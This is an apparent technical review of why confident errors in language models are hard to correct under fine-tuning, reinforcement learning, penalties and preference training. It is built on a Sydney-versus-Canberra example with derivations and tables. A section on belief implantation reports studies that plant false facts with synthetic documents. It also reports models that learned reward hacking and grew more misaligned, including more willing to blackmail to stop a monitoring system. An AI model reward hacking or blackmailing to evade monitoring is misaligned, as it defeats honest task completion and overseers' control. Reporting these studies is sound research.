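Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026) give nearly the opposite advice in *Probability-Entropy Calibration*. They recommend strong emphasis on positions where the model is confidently wrong, and less on positions where several words would do equally well. Their weight compares the example token's rank among the model's predictions with the rank expected from the model's uncertainty. If "Canberra" ranks second behind a near-certain "Sydney", the weight is about 1.3, compared with Diao and colleagues' 0.00017. Yu and colleagues report better results in math and code than with weights based on probability or entropy alone. The two sets of results don't conflict, because Yu and colleagues judged their method mainly by reasoning accuracy,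 while Diao and colleagues were mainly concerned with what the model forgets. *InfoSFT* (2026) recommends emphasizing tokens of middling confidence, which would also give little weight to confident errors.

Another popular change to the loss has the same drawback for a simpler reason. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, multiply each token's cross-entropy by the token's current probability, which they treat as a constant when computing the gradient. They call the method dynamic fine-tuning (DFT). This cancels the factor of 1/*p* that separates cross-entropy from expected reward:

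$$-\,p\,\nabla \ln p = -\nabla p$$

DFT therefore trains the model as if it earned a reward of 1 for producing the example token and 0 for anything else. Wu and colleagues intended this because they regard the 1/*p* factor in ordinary fine-tuning as a flaw that makes training unstable. Without that factor, however, a confident error takes as long to correct as it does under expected reward.

| Loss on the example answer | Weight on the cross-entropy gradient at *g* = 10 | Time to draw level, *g* = 5 | Time to draw level, *g* = 10 |
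|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| Entropy-weighted | 0.00017 | 52 | 3,350 |
| Probability-weighted (DFT) | 0.000045 | 79 | 11,023 |

DFT doesn't require the model to sample the right answer, because the developer supplies it at every step. It also weights each token separately. When Wu and colleagues instead used the probability of the complete answer as the weight, which is closer to rewarding whole answers, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.75 on five math benchmarks, about the same as its 15.92 before training. The probabilities of whole answers were so small that the loss provided almost no training signal. With separate token weights, the model averaged 31.58, compared with only 18.01 for ordinary fine-tuning.

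On factual questions, however, DFT did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers from Wikipedia, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.24 to 36.62 percent, while DFT lowered it to 30.14 percent. Wu and colleagues say this is because their method "tends to reinforce the model's existing beliefs".

*Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) found the same reversal across a wider range of tasks when it compared cross-entropy with a loss that maximizes *p* directly, which is essentially DFT. On math, where models already gave the example tokens an average probability of around 0.8, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 32.75 after training to maximize *p* and 17.00 after training with cross-entropy. Excluding tokens with a probability below 0.2 raised the cross-entropy score to 32.04, so the unlikely tokens caused most of the gap. On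 text puzzles that models had rarely seen in pretraining, where the average probability was around 0.01, Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2 percent exactly after training with cross-entropy and none after training to maximize *p*.

The puzzles show what happens when *p* is small, but not what happens when the model is also confident in a different answer. Li and colleagues model a weak starting point as an even spread over the vocabulary, and they name confident hallucinations as a case where probability is a poor guide to ability. Someone following their advice could easily choose the wrong objective here, because most of the tokens in an explanation of Australian government are familiar. The average probability would be high, which would favor maximizing *p*, even though the one token that needs correcting has a probability of 0.000045.

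### Whether longer pretraining makes correction harder

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that longer pretraining can leave a model worse after fine-tuning. This differs from the weaker response to fine-tuning that one might expect if confidence made models hard to train. They took copies of the one-billion-parameter model OLMo-1B saved at different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. The copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning but worse afterward, scoring up to 3 percent lower on a test of instruction following and about 2 percent lower on general benchmarks. A 7-billion-parameter version showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

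To find the cause, Springer and colleagues pretrained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added random noise of a fixed size to their weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise worsened its predictions. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. This is nearly the opposite of saturation, in which a small change to the weights should barely alter the output. Smaller updates do less damage, but the model may then fail to learn the new skill.

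The extra confidence is also too small to matter much. In the two-answer model, going from 2.3 to 3 trillion tokens widens a gap by the logarithm of 3/2.3, or about 0.27. Training with cross-entropy reverses that increase in 0.13 units of time.

The reason for the growing fragility is still unsettled, and *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) examines learning rates as a possible cause. The damage is at least partly avoidable. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026), OLMo-1B suffered less of it when training moved gradually from the pretraining loss to the instruction data, or when some pretraining text stayed in the mix throughout. Pretraining choices also matter. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that models pretrained with stronger weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero, did better after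 fine-tuning on six reasoning datasets. This is consistent with the saturation argument, because weight decay also limits how far logits can grow, but better scores after fine-tuning don't show that the models had been less confident.

### How far a correction spreads

A model that has learned to answer "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital may have learned the fact or only a reply to a familiar question. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) built tests to distinguish the two. They replaced true beliefs with false ones, the opposite of what a developer fixing errors does. Cross-entropy loss makes no distinction between true and false answers, but a true fact usually fits the rest of the model's training data, so correcting a real error may be easier than their results suggest.

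Researchers implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, a second model wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated it as true, and the researchers fine-tuned the target model on these along with ordinary web text. One fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test this belief, they asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. In other tests, they told the model that its training had included something false, or had another model argue against the belief for four turns.

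Most of the plausible falsehoods passed. The retrained models used them in practical tasks and defended them in debate. AlphaEdit, a technique that alters selected weights to change a specific association, did much worse and seldom produced a coherent belief. Training the fact into the weights also worked better than supplying it in a prompt, even for a model trained to believe whatever facts its prompt lists. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found that such a model abandoned those beliefs more easily when a user pushed back over several turns.

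How far a belief spread depended on the variety of the training text. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but reduced their diversity, until one model trained only on paraphrases of a single description. That model answered direct questions about the fact as well as the others did, but used the fact much less often in related tasks and reasoning. A developer who tested the correction only by rewording the question would have missed the difference. Training on conversations instead of documents also worked, but less well when the loss covered only the assistant's replies, as is standard when fine-tuning chat models.

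Prior confidence also mattered. On most of the tests, the log probability that the original model gave the false option accounted for around 60 percent of the variation in success between facts. This supports the idea that firmly held beliefs resist correction, but a weak gradient doesn't explain the resistance. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, so the training had clearly affected it. Yet when the researchers asked it to find the mistake in a text stating the law, it identified the law as false. The old belief had survived in contexts that the new documents didn't cover well enough. For another very implausible fact, training on 2,000 distinct documents instead of 40,000, for the same number of steps, lowered the share of answers that agreed with the fact from 80 to 50 percent.

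Even a new belief that passes all these tests may not have displaced the old one. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to change how Llama 3.3 70B views reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a task's scoring to earn reward without doing the task. Models that learn to reward hack in training can then misbehave much more broadly. Telling the model during that training that the hacking is acceptable prevents this spread, so they tried to teach the model the same idea beforehand, using about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find bugs.

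By the usual measures it worked. The model approved of reward hacking when asked directly, applied the idea to related questions and held to it under challenge. The researchers then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding problems it could solve only by cheating. It became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs against their 0.25 to 0.36. When the researchers instead used documents to link reward hacking to ethical views the model had no prior association with, the models that later learned to cheat did take on those views.

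Jose and Stastny conclude that this kind of training can add an association but is unreliable at overriding one. Even before reinforcement learning, the documents made the model more willing to use blackmail to stop a monitoring system, which complicates the comparison, but the difference remained when the researchers left that test out. The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened the link between cheating and misconduct that they were meant to break. If so, the documents gave the model the right answers to questions about reward hacking while reinforcing the underlying association, and a stronger gradient would only have reinforced it further.

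## Why reinforcement learning stalls when every answer earns the same reward

With reinforcement learning, developers don't have to write the right answers, only score the model's answers. The model can learn from the scores only if they differ. If the Sydney model answers the capital question sixteen times and gets 0 every time, the scores don't show that any answer is better than another.

Razin and colleagues proved a theorem about this. For a single prompt, let *V* be the model's average reward, *s* the reward spread and *L* the length of an answer in tokens. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, the gradient of *V* with respect to the model's weights satisfies

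$$\|\nabla V\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma\,s^{2/3}$$

where γ is the largest effect that a small change in the weights can have on the logits at any point in an answer. Neither *L* nor γ depends on the rewards, so a spread 1,000 times smaller makes the bound 100 times smaller, and a spread of zero makes the gradient zero. Both quantities can be large in a real model, so the theorem doesn't tell developers how small the spread has to be before training stalls.

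A short calculation shows why the gradient vanishes. Policy gradient takes an average over the model's own answers:

$$\nabla V = \mathbb{E}\big[(r - V)\,\nabla \ln \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

The first factor is the difference between an answer's reward and the average. The second is a vector that points in the direction the weights should move to make that answer more likely. With a softmax output, each token adds at most √2γ to this vector's length, so its length for a whole answer is at most √2*L*γ. The average size of the first factor is at most *s*, so the gradient's length is at most √2*L*γ*s*, which is a tighter bound than the published one. In the two-answer model, the gradient is even smaller, with length √2*s*².

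The theorem also applies when the softmax isn't saturated. Suppose that when asked for Australia's capital, a model answers Sydney half the time, Melbourne 30 percent of the time and Perth 20 percent, and almost never Canberra. Small changes in the logits would shift probability among the three wrong cities, but none of those shifts would change the reward. Saturation is a special case, because a model that nearly always gives the same answer nearly always earns the same reward. The average reward doesn't matter either, so a model whose answers all earn 0.6 gets no more signal than one whose answers all earn −1.

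### How often models repeat the same mistake

Razin and colleagues considered nearly deterministic outputs rare in language models, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated that view. It still looks right for complete texts. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step, mostly in Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. Fine-tuning models into assistants cut it by a factor of 2 to 5 overall, and at the start of a reply it could fall from 12 to 1.2. But even a branching factor of 1.2 throughout a 100-token reply would leave the equivalent of 83 million equally likely texts.

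Different texts can earn the same reward. A checker that looks only at the city gives all 83 million texts the same score if they all name Sydney. It therefore matters how often a model makes the same mistake in different words, and the evidence on that is less reassuring. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examined questions on which all of a model's sampled answers agree and are wrong. As models in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families grew larger, their inconsistent errors became much rarer, while these consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that reasoning before answering makes a model's errors more consistent. It also cites a result that on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 was wrong 48 percent of the time even when more than 80 percent of its samples agreed.

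Consistent mistakes were therefore common in models released up to 2025, but these studies don't show how rare the right answers were. A right answer with a probability of 10 percent is missing from 15 samples about one time in five, yet it would be easily sampled during reinforcement learning. A logit gap of 10 makes the right answer far rarer, and a study would need tens of thousands of samples per question to detect such a gap by sampling alone.

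### What happened to prompts with little spread

Razin and colleagues looked for the effect in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. They used GPT-2 and T5-base, which are tiny by current standards, and estimated the spread of rewards for each prompt from ten sampled answers. Three of the datasets had many prompts with almost no spread and a low average reward, including NarrativeQA, which asks questions about passages of text, and ToTTo, which asks for a one-sentence description of a table. The models often continued the input instead of doing the task. Their continuations could vary widely and still earn the same low reward, so these failures did not involve the confidence that the saturation argument assumes.

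The researchers then compared each prompt's initial spread with how much training changed its average reward. The correlation was 0.48 for reinforcement learning and 0.05 for supervised fine-tuning on NarrativeQA, and 0.46 and 0.16 on ToTTo. On IMDB, a dataset of film reviews, it was 0.72 for both methods, because most low-spread prompts already earned a high reward and had little room to improve.

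These correlations could reflect either a weak gradient or a failure to sample good answers. In tests on small classifiers, the researchers ruled out sampling as the cause by computing the exact average gradient, and reinforcement learning still stalled. It also stalled when the inputs with little spread in reward started with a fairly high average reward. Adam didn't prevent this because it rescales the combined gradient for the batch rather than the gradient for each prompt. The calculation for linear models had predicted the same stall.

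Razin and colleagues also tried the usual ways to speed up reinforcement learning or increase exploration. They tested three settings of each method on NarrativeQA, and the table shows the best result for each.

| Training method | Average reward on training prompts |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, default settings | 0.101 |
| With a higher learning rate | 0.053 |
| With a higher sampling temperature | 0.077 |
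| With a bonus for entropy | 0.080 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 0.537 |

A higher learning rate scales every prompt's contribution by the same factor, so low-spread prompts don't catch up. Raising the sampling temperature makes the correct answer more likely, but it can also make the model produce mostly nonsense. In the two-answer model, doubling the temperature halves a gap of 10 and makes Canberra about 150 times as likely. A real vocabulary, however, contains tens of thousands of other tokens. If 50,000 of them have logits 20 below Sydney's, their combined probability rises from 0.01 percent at temperature 1 to 69 percent at temperature 2, while Canberra gets only 0.2 percent.

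An entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading out its probability, has the same drawback. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that this bonus speeds up learning when a learner chooses from a short list of actions, but leaves the final policy slightly biased. With so few actions, probability taken from the most likely action may well go to the best one, whereas in a language model it mostly goes to tokens that no one would want.

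Supervised fine-tuning works because it moves probability specifically to the right answer, and it can stop early and leave the rest of the training to reinforcement learning. In the two-answer model, cross-entropy narrows the gap from 10 to 3 in 3.5 units of time. Expected reward alone can then close the rest in 13 units, compared with 11,023 from the original gap. On NarrativeQA, after a short supervised stage with 40 percent of the usual steps and 1 percent of the labeled prompts, reinforcement learning reached 96 percent of the reward it achieved after a full stage.

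The 1 percent figure probably depends on what the models were getting wrong. GPT-2 and T5-base hadn't learned what the tasks were, and a few examples can teach a task format that carries over to every prompt. Factual errors have less in common, so teaching a model that Canberra is Australia's capital is unlikely to teach it that Ankara is Turkey's. A model with many such errors might need an example for each. An unwanted behavior such as flattering users is more like a task format, so a few examples could plausibly make the alternative common enough for rewards to reinforce it.

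### Groups without a right answer

Sampling makes the problem worse, because GRPO has only a small group of rollouts from which to estimate the gradient. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call a group silent if all its rollouts earn the same reward. With rewards of 1 and 0, a group of *G* rollouts is silent with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

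where *p* is the probability of a right answer. Every advantage in a silent group is zero, so the rewards have no effect on the weights. As *ExTra* (2026) points out, only the KL penalty can still act, if training uses one. For the Sydney model, that penalty would favor a reference model that also answers Sydney.

The table shows the share of groups that contain both right and wrong answers.

| Logit gap *g* | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
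|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32% | 54% | 96% |
| 5 | 5.2% | 10% | 35% |
| 7 | 0.7% | 1.4% | 5.7% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 0.07% | 0.3% |

At a gap of 10, only about one in 1,380 groups of 16 rollouts contains a right answer. A group would need about 15,300 rollouts to have an even chance of containing one.

A single right answer has a large effect when it does appear. Bay and Yearick show that a GRPO update equals the group's reward standard deviation multiplied by the difference between two average directions: the one that makes its right answers more likely and the one that makes its wrong answers more likely. With *k* right answers, the standard deviation is

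$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

When one answer in 16 is right, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.24, about half the maximum of 0.5 for an evenly split group. The model therefore stays the same for a long time and then changes noticeably, so it is hard to tell from a short run whether training is working.

Larger groups help only to a limited extent. In the two-answer model, increasing the group size from eight to 16 cuts the time needed to close a gap of 10 from about 4,200 units to about 2,850. But each update uses twice as many rollouts, so the total number of rollouts rises by more than a third.

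Silent groups are common in practice, but most of them probably don't come from confident errors. Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a collection of about 215,000 math problems, each attempted 64 times by Llama-3.1-8B. They estimated that 44 percent of the problems would give a silent group of eight, and 32 percent a silent group of 16. Some of these groups are silent because the model nearly always solves the problem, which does no harm. The model solved 7.2 percent of the problems every time and never solved 4.0 percent. On some of the problems it never solved, it may have given a different wrong answer each time.

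### Skipping silent groups or getting signal from them

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups of answers that all earn the same reward and samples more until it has a full batch of groups with mixed rewards. Bay and Yearick tested this in a simulation of 6,000 prompts, each with its own single logit and a starting difficulty drawn from Big-Math. After 150 steps, ordinary GRPO had raised the success rate on the hardest quarter of the prompts to 99 percent. DAPO reached that rate faster but needed 3.5 times as many samples. The simulated prompts shared no weights, so these figures are weak evidence of how much DAPO would help a language model.

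Discarding groups in which every answer earns the same reward is useful for difficult prompts, but it can exclude a confident error from training. DAPO would need about 22,000 rollouts on average to get one mixed group on the Australian question. If it moves on to other prompts instead, it never corrects the answer. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes a related method, GRESO, which predicts which prompts will be uninformative and skips them before sampling. This saves more computation but makes training even less likely to encounter the rare right answer.

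Another method in the same survey, RL-ZVP, uses the entropy of the model's predictions to assign nonzero advantages to groups whose answers all earn the same reward. Bay and Yearick mention a simpler option, which scores each answer against a fixed standard instead of the group's average. With either method, a group of 16 wrong answers can change the weights, but neither can identify Canberra as the right answer when no rollout contains it. If the answer is Sydney in all 16 rollouts, the update can at most make Sydney less likely. The saturation argument does apply here, because sampling an answer with a probability of 0.99995 barely moves its logit, whatever the advantage.

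Correcting a confident error requires exposing the model to the right answer. A hint in the prompt could do this without a full example answer. If a hint raised the probability of Canberra to 12 percent, 87 percent of groups of 16 answers would contain both right and wrong ones. But the model would be learning to answer the question with a hint, and the improvement would still have to carry over to the question without it.

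Supervised fine-tuning has limits here too. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems for between one and nearly six passes, then gave each version 400 steps of GRPO with groups of eight. Before reinforcement learning, the longest-trained version solved the most test problems per attempt, 18.7 percent compared with 15.1 percent for the shortest-trained version. During reinforcement learning it did worst, and its best score for solving a problem within ten attempts was 48 percent, compared with 81 percent for the shortest-trained version.

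Aphale and Liu attribute this to a loss of variety in the model's answers, which leaves GRPO with too many silent groups. With groups of eight, most groups are silent once the success rate drops below 8.3 percent, and in one run the longest-trained version's rate had fallen to 2 percent by step 200. Silent groups can explain why that version had trouble recovering, but not why its success rate fell, because it started well above the threshold and a silent group doesn't push the model in any direction. The two versions also differed much less in a separate evaluation with 128 samples per problem. After reinforcement learning, the longest-trained version solved 55 percent of the problems within ten attempts, down from 70 percent, and the shortest-trained version solved 60 percent, down from 66.

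Neither a KL penalty nor label smoothing, which trains a model toward slightly less certain targets, fixed the problem in the longest-trained version. A larger model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, started with success rates of 35 to 41 percent, and extra fine-tuning did not harm it. Supervised fine-tuning therefore helps later reinforcement learning when it adds answers the model would not have given, but may hurt when it keeps repeating examples the model has already learned.

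### When the scores differ for the wrong reasons

Reward models give graded scores, so in RLHF a whole group of answers rarely earns exactly the same reward, but the scores can still be too close together to be useful. Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models. One ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave them similar scores, and it improved the language model more slowly than less accurate reward models whose scores differed more. Across the reward models, the variance of the scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the increase in the reward used for training after one pass through the data, and 0.83 with the increase in the true reward.

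A reward model that does well on a benchmark can therefore work poorly for training a particular language model. It may rank Canberra far above Sydney, but that ranking doesn't help if the language model only ever answers Sydney.

The source of the spread in rewards also matters. Suppose 16 replies all name Sydney and a reward model scores them between 0.70 and 0.72, depending on how well they are written. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so these small differences have as much effect as differences between 0 and 1. The gradient is then strong, but it trains the model to write better while still naming the wrong city. Developers who monitored only the reward spread or the size of the gradient would not notice the problem.

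### When worse answers strengthen a wrong one

Graded rewards can even make a confident error stronger before training starts to correct it, but only if there are at least three possible answers. Suppose a reward model gives 1 to a reply that names Canberra, 0.9 to a fluent reply that names Sydney and 0 to a garbled reply. The logits start at −1, 5 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.24 percent for Canberra, 98 percent for Sydney and 1.8 percent for the garbled reply. Apart from the city names, this is one of the cases Mei and Osband simulate.

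Under exact policy gradient, each answer's logit changes at a speed equal to its probability times its advantage:

$$\dot z_a = \pi_a\,(r_a - V)$$

The average reward is 0.884. Sydney earns 0.9, which is slightly above average only because the garbled replies pull the average down. Canberra has a larger advantage, 0.116 compared with Sydney's 0.016, but Sydney is about 400 times as likely, so Sydney's logit rises about 55 times as fast. Although Canberra is the best answer, its probability falls at first, by about 1.5 percent of its value per unit of time.

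Near this starting point, Sydney's probability keeps growing relative to Canberra's until Canberra is about 4.5 times as likely as the garbled reply, up from about one-seventh as likely at the start. This threshold rises as the difference in reward between the best answer and the entrenched one shrinks. The reward spread in this example is 0.12, so there is still a gradient, but it mainly reflects the difference between Sydney and the garbled replies.

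Mei and colleagues show how sensitive the outcome is to the learner's starting probabilities. In their example, three actions earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the worst one starts with a probability of 94 percent. If the best action starts at 5 percent and the second-best at 1 percent, the learner is close to the optimum after 100 updates. If those two probabilities are swapped, the learner first moves toward the second-best action and needs more than 7,000 updates to get away from it. A learner can thus get stuck on a fairly good answer during reinforcement learning even if it wasn't confident in that answer beforehand.

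The trap can only occur when some answers score worse than the entrenched one. If a checker gives 1 to Canberra and 0 to everything else, the entrenched answer, Sydney, never scores above average, so its logit never rises under the exact gradient. The trap is therefore a bigger concern with reward models and partial credit than with right-or-wrong checks.

Laroche and Tachet des Combes prove that a modified version of their cross-entropy update avoids the trap, because it always gives the largest probability increase to the action with the highest estimated value. But this version needs a value estimate for every action, and a developer who already knows that Canberra is the best answer can use supervised fine-tuning instead.

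Mei and Osband propose a method that doesn't need this knowledge, called Delightful Policy Gradient. It multiplies each answer's contribution to the gradient by a weight

$$w_a = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-(r_a - V)\,\ell_a/\eta\big)}, \qquad \ell_a = -\ln \pi_a$$

where ℓ is the answer's surprisal, which is large for unlikely answers, and η is a temperature. An answer that does better than average gets a weight above 0.5, and one that does worse gets a weight below 0.5. The weight moves further toward 1 or 0 the less likely the answer is and the further its reward is from the average. As η approaches zero, every answer with a below-average reward drops out. The table shows the effect on the example at the starting point.

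| Method | Weights (Canberra, Sydney, garbled) | Speed of Canberra's logit | Speed of Sydney's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 1, 1, 1 | 0.00028 | 0.0156 |
| Delightful Policy Gradient, η = 1 | 0.67, 0.50, 0.03 | 0.00017 | 0.00041 |
| Same method, η close to 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.00024 | 0.00004 |

With η = 1, Sydney's logit still rises faster than Canberra's at first, but only 2.4 times as fast instead of 55 times. With η close to zero, Canberra's logit rises almost six times as fast as Sydney's. Canberra's logit doesn't rise any faster than under ordinary policy gradient, so the whole improvement comes from strengthening Sydney less.

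For η close to zero, Mei and Osband prove a bound on the time the learner needs to make the best answer as likely as the entrenched one, or to leave the region near the entrenched answer:

$$T \le \frac{4K}{\Delta\,\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{wrong}}}{\pi_{\text{right}}}$$

Here *K* is the number of answers, Δ is the difference in reward between the right answer and the entrenched one, and ε is the initial probability of everything except the entrenched answer. The bound applies if the right answer's initial probability is at least ε/*K*. Mei and Osband call the bound logarithmic because the logarithm, which is the logit gap, replaces a potentially exponential delay.

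However, the factor 1/ε also depends on the model's confidence. It is about 22,000 when there are only two answers and the gap is 10. With only two answers, there is no worse answer to remove, and under the formula for η close to zero, the gap closes at a speed of 2*p*(1 − *p*)², slightly slower than the 2*p*(1 − *p*) of ordinary policy gradient. The method stops bad alternatives from strengthening a confident error, but it still can't correct the error until the model produces the right answer.

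Mei and Osband also tested the method on a network with shared weights. They first trained a small network for between 1 and 10,000 steps to give the same digit for every handwritten digit. They then trained it for 10,000 steps with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. Under ordinary policy gradient, the longer the network had trained on that one answer, the more mistakes it made at the end. This is good evidence that entrenchment slows reinforcement learning in a real network, even with Adam. With the new method, the final error rate was about the same however long the earlier training had lasted.

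The three-answer trap doesn't easily explain that success, because every wrong digit earned 0. When the entrenched digit was wrong, no other answer scored lower. But the network used the same weights for every picture, which may have produced a similar effect. About a tenth of the pictures did show the entrenched digit, and rewarding the network for those could have strengthened the same answer on all the others.

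Shared weights can also make the method fail. Mei and Osband construct a case in which a single weight sets the probability of taking an action in two equally common situations. The action earns 10 in one and −100 in the other, while doing nothing always earns 0, so the best policy is never to act. Ordinary policy gradient learns this. With η close to zero, the new method ignores the penalty because it is below average, and the learner learns to take the action one time in 11, for an average reward of about −4. With η = 1, it takes the action slightly more often. Safety training often aims to eliminate rare but very harmful outputs, and a method that gives little weight to rare failures could leave some in place.

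## Penalties, preference pairs and the pull of the reference model

Developers often know that an answer is wrong before they have a correct one. They can penalize the wrong answer directly, or pair it with a better answer and train the model to prefer that one. Either way, training lowers the probability of a particular text. The effect on a confident error depends on which text that is and which other texts become more likely in its place.

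### Penalizing the wrong answer

The simplest penalty lowers the log-probability of the wrong answer. It pushes that answer's logit down with a strength equal to 1 minus the answer's probability. *GAW-PO* (2026) gives the combined size of the pushes on all the logits as twice that amount. For the Sydney model, the push on "Sydney" is only 0.000045, so this penalty needs about 11,000 units of time to close a gap of 10 in the two-answer model.

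Saturation depends on how the penalty is written, and a different penalty, unlikelihood loss, restores the push. If the wrong answer has probability *q*, the loss is −ln(1 − *q*) and the push on the wrong answer's logit is *q*, which is 0.99995 for "Sydney". In the two-answer model, 1 − *q* is the probability of "Canberra", so unlikelihood loss is identical to cross-entropy on the right answer and closes the gap in 5.5 units.

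With more than two possible answers, both penalties raise the logit of every answer except the penalized one in proportion to its current probability, so the runner-up gains the most. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) derives the same rule for penalties in reinforcement learning. Suppose the Sydney model puts 88 percent of its remaining 0.0045 percent on Melbourne and the rest on Canberra. Unlikelihood loss brings Sydney down to 50 percent in about 5.6 units of time, but Melbourne then has almost all of the other half and Canberra has 0.05 percent. Melbourne goes from about seven times as likely as Canberra to more than 900 times as likely. The plain log-probability penalty changes the logits in the same proportions, so it reaches the same probabilities, but much more slowly.

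There is some evidence that this happens in real models. *Edits Without Abilities* (2026) describes direct edits to the weights of a small vision-language model. In five of six tasks, suppressing a bad token promoted the next wrong one. Matching the model's first tokens to those of reference answers worked better, but requires having such answers. *ReLearn* (2025) studies unlearning, which tries to remove specific knowledge from a model, often by penalizing texts that contain it. After such training, the token that had ranked second in a Llama 2 model became the first choice, and further penalties scattered the probability over random tokens.

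The runner-up may also be the same error in different words. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, trained a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model to forget facts about authors, including that one author "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". Training with a widely used penalty lowered the model's score for the probability of that sentence from 0.98 to 0.06. But when asked about the author's language, the model still revealed the fact, answering, "She mainly writes in English."

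As a remedy, Li and colleagues penalize both the original target and the answers the model would otherwise give most confidently. This is reasonable for forgetting, where any answer that omits the fact will do. When the goal is to correct an error, the added penalties only remove more wrong answers, and the model still has to find the right one among those that remain.

### How penalizing an unlikely answer strengthens the favorite

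Training can also penalize an answer the model would hardly ever give. Ren and Sutherland (2025) showed in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that such a penalty can strengthen whatever answer the model already favors, which they call the squeezing effect.

Suppose a model answers Sydney 90 percent of the time, Canberra 8 percent, Melbourne 1.9 percent and Perth 0.1 percent, and training penalizes Perth with one step of size 1. Perth's logit falls by 1 minus its probability, or 0.999. Every other answer's logit rises by its probability, so Sydney's rises by 0.90, Canberra's by 0.08 and Melbourne's by 0.019. Sydney's large increase makes the sum of the exponentiated logits 2.3 times as large, so Canberra and Melbourne end up with smaller shares even though their logits rose slightly.

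| Answer | Before | After penalizing Perth | After penalizing Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 90.0% | 95.4% | 88.4% |
| Canberra | 8.0% | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| Melbourne | 1.9% | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Perth | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.1% |

Perth's probability was already close to zero, so nearly all of Sydney's gain came from Canberra and Melbourne. Canberra, the right answer, lost more than half its probability because training penalized Perth, another wrong answer. The same penalty on Sydney would have raised Canberra's probability slightly.

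Ren and Sutherland prove that, in a classifier where only the final layer changes, the penalized answer always loses probability and the most likely of the other answers always gains it. They also observed, but did not prove, that the remaining answers tend to lose more when the distribution is more concentrated and when the penalized answer was less likely to begin with.

The effect can entrench an error much faster than ordinary training, which takes about 11,000 units of time to build a gap of 10 between the logits. When the model is already almost sure of Sydney, a constant penalty on Perth raises Sydney's logit by about 1 per unit of time and leaves Canberra's almost unchanged, so ten units would widen the gap between them from 10 to 20. Training with cross-entropy on the right answer could still close that gap in about 10 units, but training on expected reward would need about 240 million.

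Preference training adds a push toward a better answer, which can cancel the penalty's effect on other answers. If a pair prefers "Canberra" to "Perth" as a one-word reply, the push toward Canberra lowers Sydney's logit by exactly as much as the penalty on Perth raises it. The two cancel only while the replies share the same preceding text. Once the replies differ, the model predicts their later tokens in different contexts, and no push toward a preferred token offsets the penalty on the rejected reply's tokens. Ren and Sutherland expect squeezing there, but leave a full analysis of the interaction to later work.

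They tested the prediction on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 preference pairs from each of two datasets. For 500 prompts, they tracked the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, rephrasings of both, and unrelated text. During DPO, all of these eventually became less likely, including the preferred answers that training was meant to promote. To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred answer. The total log-probability of those top tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Longer supervised fine-tuning before DPO made the probabilities of the other answers fall faster, as expected if the extra training left the model more certain and the rejected answers less likely.

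These results are good evidence that the effect occurs in language models. They don't show that the effect entrenched errors, because the researchers didn't check whether the favored tokens were wrong. The favored tokens may just have been common words or repeated phrases.

As a remedy, Ren and Sutherland propose fine-tuning the model on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones before starting DPO, so that the later penalty falls on answers the model is likely to give. In their test on Qwen1.5-1.8B, this made the model slightly worse before DPO. But after four passes of DPO, ChatGPT chose its answers over those of a model trained the usual way in 69 percent of comparisons, and Claude did so in 60 percent.

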